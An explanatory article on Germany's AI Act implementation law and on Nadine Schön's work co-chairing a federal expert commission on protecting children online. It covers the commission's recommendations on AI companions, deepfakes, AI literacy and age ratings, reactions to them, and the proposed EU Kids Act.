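Germany also needed its own law, mainly to decide which authorities would enforce the AI Act. It missed the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 because the previous coalition had collapsed early, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The government (Bundesregierung) introduced its bill, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in March 2026, and the Bundestag scheduled the vote for 11 June.

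The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the central authority among several. The industry association Bitkom welcomed this on the day of the vote in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), because companies would know who was responsible for what. The arrangement addresses the Union's 2023 warning against fragmented supervision, in which the Union cited German data protection, where each of the sixteen states has its own authority. The Union also wanted the Act interpreted the same way in all 27 member states, but the bill cannot ensure this because Germany can organise only its own authorities.

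## What has Schön said about AI rules since leaving parliament?

Schön has made no known public statement about the AI Act since leaving parliament in March 2025. Her recorded statements from 2025 and 2026, made as co-chair of the federal expert commission, are about protecting children online. In April 2026 she said there was no real regulatory gap in this field. Four months later, however, the commission published a detailed recommendation that identified a regulatory gap for AI companions, chatbots designed to create emotional closeness.

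### The expert commission and its reports

Schön and Olaf Köller, a psychologist and professor of education in Kiel, chaired the expert commission "Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt" (protection of children and young people in the digital world). Karin Prien, the CDU minister for education and family affairs, set it up in September 2025, as the coalition agreement required, to analyse what digital technology means for children and make specific recommendations. Its 18 members came from fields such as law, medicine, criminology and educational research, according to *Protection, Empowerment, and Participation*, a notice from the media research institute Leibniz-HBI. A presentation of the commission's work to the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, covered four topics: AI, online protection, health and media literacy.

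Schön told the Rheinische Post that the expert panel on digital child protection would first meet on 30 September 2025, according to osna.fm's *Germany Launches Digital Child Protection Expert Panel*. The members split into three working groups and by February had written the *Bestandsaufnahme* (2026), a survey of the research and the law, which they published on 20 April. They presented 56 recommendations on 24 June and longer versions in August. The final report followed on 11 September at a conference in Berlin, according to the Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt*.

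### "No real regulatory deficit"

Schön commented on the legal framework when the stocktaking was published. The news agency epd quoted one sentence from her: "Ein wirkliches Regulierungsdefizit sieht man nicht" (one does not see a real regulatory deficit). According to epd's report, which the Swiss website Livenet reprinted as *Jugendschutz im Netz* (2026), she said the problems were in applying and enforcing the rules, and that state, federal and EU rules partly overlapped.

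Because she used the German "man" (one), it is unclear whether she was giving her own opinion or summarising the stocktaking. She was also talking about the law on protecting minors online in general, so the remark is weak evidence of her view of the AI Act. Her complaint about overlapping rules resembles the Union's objection to double regulation, but she was referring to three levels of government.

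The expert commission's later findings support her only in part. *Entwicklung stärken, Verantwortung übernehmen* (2026), the long version of its recommendations, cites a survey in which 27% of ten- and eleven-year-olds named TikTok as their favourite app, although TikTok's terms set a minimum age of 13. The commission found no effective age checks on any major social media platform. This is a failure of enforcement, as Schön said. But the commission also considered the relevant article of the Digital Services Act (DSA) too vague, which is a fault in the law itself.

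Schön's other known statements are more general. In April she said that effective protection needs regulation, education and technical precautions together, as quoted in heise online's *Minimum age for social media*. When the recommendations came out in June, she said that for the expert commission "protection, empowerment, and participation go hand in hand". These statements show that she publicly supported the overall approach, but not that she argued for any particular rule on AI.

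### What the expert commission recommended on AI

One of the expert commission's five guiding principles, set out in its English summary, *Strengthening Development, Taking Responsibility* (2026), is to treat generative AI as a cross-cutting issue and to follow the precautionary principle. That principle allows lawmakers to act against a possible serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. The main recommendations on AI would involve several different laws:

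| Recommendation | Who would have to do what | Law |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions | The EU sets a minimum age of 13; providers check ages and protect users against emotional dependence | AI Act or the planned Digital Fairness Act |
| Age ratings | The federal and state parliaments add AI risks to the criteria; providers and regulators apply them | Youth Protection Act and the states' treaty on minors in the media |
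| Sexual deepfakes | The Bundestag passes a law on digital violence; the government supports an EU ban on "nudify" apps | New German law and AI Act |
| AI certificate for children | A federal agency organises a course; schools and youth services offer it | Article 4 of the AI Act |
| Child-friendly AI | Germany takes the initiative; the EU and member states set up regulatory sandboxes | Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act |
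| Toys with AI | A federal agency leads work on a safety seal; manufacturers and retailers adopt it | Industry seal building on the AI Act and DSA |

The recommendation on companions is the most restrictive. The expert commission warned that children could become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without understanding its technical limits or commercial purpose, and referred to deaths that had already occurred. Besides checking ages, providers would have to choose suitable default settings and make clear that the relationship is not with a human, and they would face penalties for not complying. The commission acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete and that companions with good safeguards could also offer advice and help.

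It wrote that the AI Act and the DSA did not adequately address the dangers of chatbots, and called this a "Regulierungsdefizit", the word Schön had used in April. Both statements can be true, because laws can be broadly sufficient and still have a gap for a new kind of product. It is unclear whether Schön saw this gap in April, came to see it later or disagreed with the wording.

Article 5 of the AI Act already covers part of the gap. It bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, but only if they materially distort the person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority would have to show this for each product. A minimum age is much easier to apply, since the authority only has to show that a provider let in children under 13.

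An age limit for AI companions is difficult to design because the term is hard to define. The expert commission conceded that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude can carry the same risks, and that children can turn an ordinary chatbot into a companion through its settings. An age limit only on products sold as companions would still let a twelve-year-old ask another chatbot to play a friend, but a limit on every chatbot capable of doing so could also keep children away from the educational tools the commission wants to encourage.

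The proposed change to age ratings is more modest. Since 2021, German law has covered how a service works as well as what it shows, including in-app purchases and contact with strangers. The law's examples do not include chatbots or image generators. The states' treaty also refers to "content", which a chatbot produces only after the user has typed something, so it is unclear whether the rules apply. The amendment would settle this, and a higher rating could then restrict access for younger children.

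On sexual deepfakes, the expert commission mainly backed existing plans. It wanted the Bundestag to pass the justice ministry's bill quickly and the government to support the European Parliament's proposed ban on nudify apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. It also wanted a public information campaign to accompany the new rules. To show how fast the problem was growing, the commission cited the American clearing house NCMEC, which received 4,700 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2023 and more than 1.3 million in 2025. These figures count reports, not victims or separate images, and can also rise because companies search more thoroughly.

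Police and complaints offices would get more staff and money to search for abuse images themselves, and a shared database of known images. The database would store hashes, short codes calculated from a file that let software recognise a copy without anyone having to look at it again. This helps little against newly generated pictures, because their hashes are not yet in the database. The expert commission therefore also wanted tools that detect unknown material. It limited the proposal to publicly available images, excluding private messages.

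In education, the best-known proposal is the "KI-Seepferdchen" (AI seahorse), named after the badge that German children earn for learning to swim. Schools would have to offer this online certificate, at first to primary school pupils, but taking it would be voluntary. The expert commission thought the law required schools to offer it, because Article 4 of the AI Act obliges organisations to support AI literacy among people who use AI on their behalf. Article 4 plausibly applies when a teacher has a class use a chatbot, but less plausibly when a pupil uses one at home. For secondary schools, the commission wanted AI in the curriculum, more computer science and better training for teachers.

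Other proposals would promote AI for children. The sandboxes would help developers build child-friendly systems in Europe, although the expert commission expected high costs and a wait of more than five years. It also recommended funding child-friendly online services, including AI, and research into how social media and AI applications affect children. The toy seal would encourage manufacturers to protect children's conversations and data, but the commission noted that cheaper toys without the seal could gain market share.

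The expert commission sorted all 56 recommendations by the stage of a child's life and by who bears the main responsibility. The AI certificate appears under ages six to nine, and the rules on AI companions appear under the duties of providers. For social media, the commission offered a choice between a general minimum age of 13 and restrictions based on the risks of each service and function. Under both options, the rules should apply across the EU. For AI companions, it proposed only a fixed age limit.

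### Does this fit Schön's earlier views?

The expert commission's proposals appear to conflict with positions that Schön and the Union have taken. In 2018 Schön described AI as a tool and blamed harm on the people who use it, whereas the commission wants to hold providers responsible for how they design companions. She had also complained that Germans dwelt too much on the dangers of AI, and a precautionary rule gives weight to dangers that researchers have not yet fully established. New duties for chatbots would add to EU, federal and state rules that she has said already overlap. The commission also listed the DSA's exemption for small and micro firms as a gap in protection, while the Union had wanted more relief for small firms in the AI Act.

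But the recommendations can also follow from judging AI by its use. The same language model can be used to simulate a boyfriend for an eleven-year-old or to help her with fractions. The expert commission wanted to restrict the first use and encourage the second, as a risk-based approach would. Stricter rules for children do not imply that all AI needs them, although adults would also have to prove their age to use an AI companion. The commission's emphasis on education and its concern about deepfakes resemble what Schön wrote in 2018.

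The second reading fits most of the recommendations better, because they clarify existing rules, teach children about AI or promote suitable products. It fits the age limit on companions less well, because the limit would apply even to safe products. Restrictions on specific functions, as in the second option for social media, would fit a use-based approach better. Neither reading is evidence that Schön changed her mind, since she is not known to have publicly argued for the age limit.

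### Reactions and the proposed EU Kids Act

Most public reactions focused on social media. Bitkom (2026), the industry association, welcomed the expert commission's proposal of a risk-based approach as well as a ban, and said good protection needed no "Verbotsreflex" (reflex to ban things). Its members would have to comply with any new rules, so it has an interest in the more flexible option. But the Bundesjugendring, the umbrella body for youth organisations, has no such interest, and its *Expert Commission on the Protection of Children and Young People* also welcomed the broader approach. *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt*, from the child and youth welfare association AGJ, was broadly positive too.

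Critics wanted faster action and clearer decisions. A commentary in Belltower.News, *Social-Media-Debatte* (2026), called the recommendations constructive but said that recommendations were not enough. Köver (2026) noted in *Expert\*innen-Kommission schlägt Alternativen zum Social-Media-Verbot vor* that the expert commission had passed the decision on a ban back to politicians by offering two options. Prien preferred the minimum age of 13 and wanted a European solution.

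Six days after the final report, news broke of a stricter plan from the European Commission. It would bar children under 13 from social media and require platforms to keep chatbots out of young people's accounts by default, according to ntv's *EU-Kommission will KI-Chatbots aus Jugend-Accounts aussperren* (2026). The draft law, the EU Kids Act, would limit 13- and 14-year-olds to restricted accounts under parental supervision and allow independent accounts from age 15, as Schmidt (2026) reported in *Jugendschutzkommission sieht Plattformen in der Pflicht*.

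The German experts also wanted EU-wide rules and safe default settings, but they rejected a uniform minimum age of 15 or 16 because it would exclude young people from public life. The European draft is therefore stricter for 13- and 14-year-olds, though it does not shut them out completely. Its rule on chatbots, as ntv described it, concerns those within young people's social media accounts, and the default setting would protect teenagers as well. The German age limit would also cover separate companion apps, but 13-year-olds could use them with safeguards.

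Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which began in December 2025, suggests that age limits can fail. Stephan Dreyer, a media law researcher, said in Leibniz-HBI's *Vom australischen Social Media Verbot zum EU KIDS Act* that young people there were still on the platforms, and that their parents supervised them less because they believed the state had taken care of it. He saw more promise in the draft's rules on how companies design their services.

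At a discussion in Berlin in October, representatives of Google and Microsoft said parents also had a duty to work out safety with their children. Tobias Schmid, the German media authorities' representative for Europe, called it "spectacularly naive" to hand the responsibility to parents, and demanded absolute clarity about what platforms are responsible for. Schmidt also reported that Schmid doubted whether the European Commission could enforce the DSA and the new draft. Schön had named enforcement as a problem in April, but she has made no known public statement on the draft.
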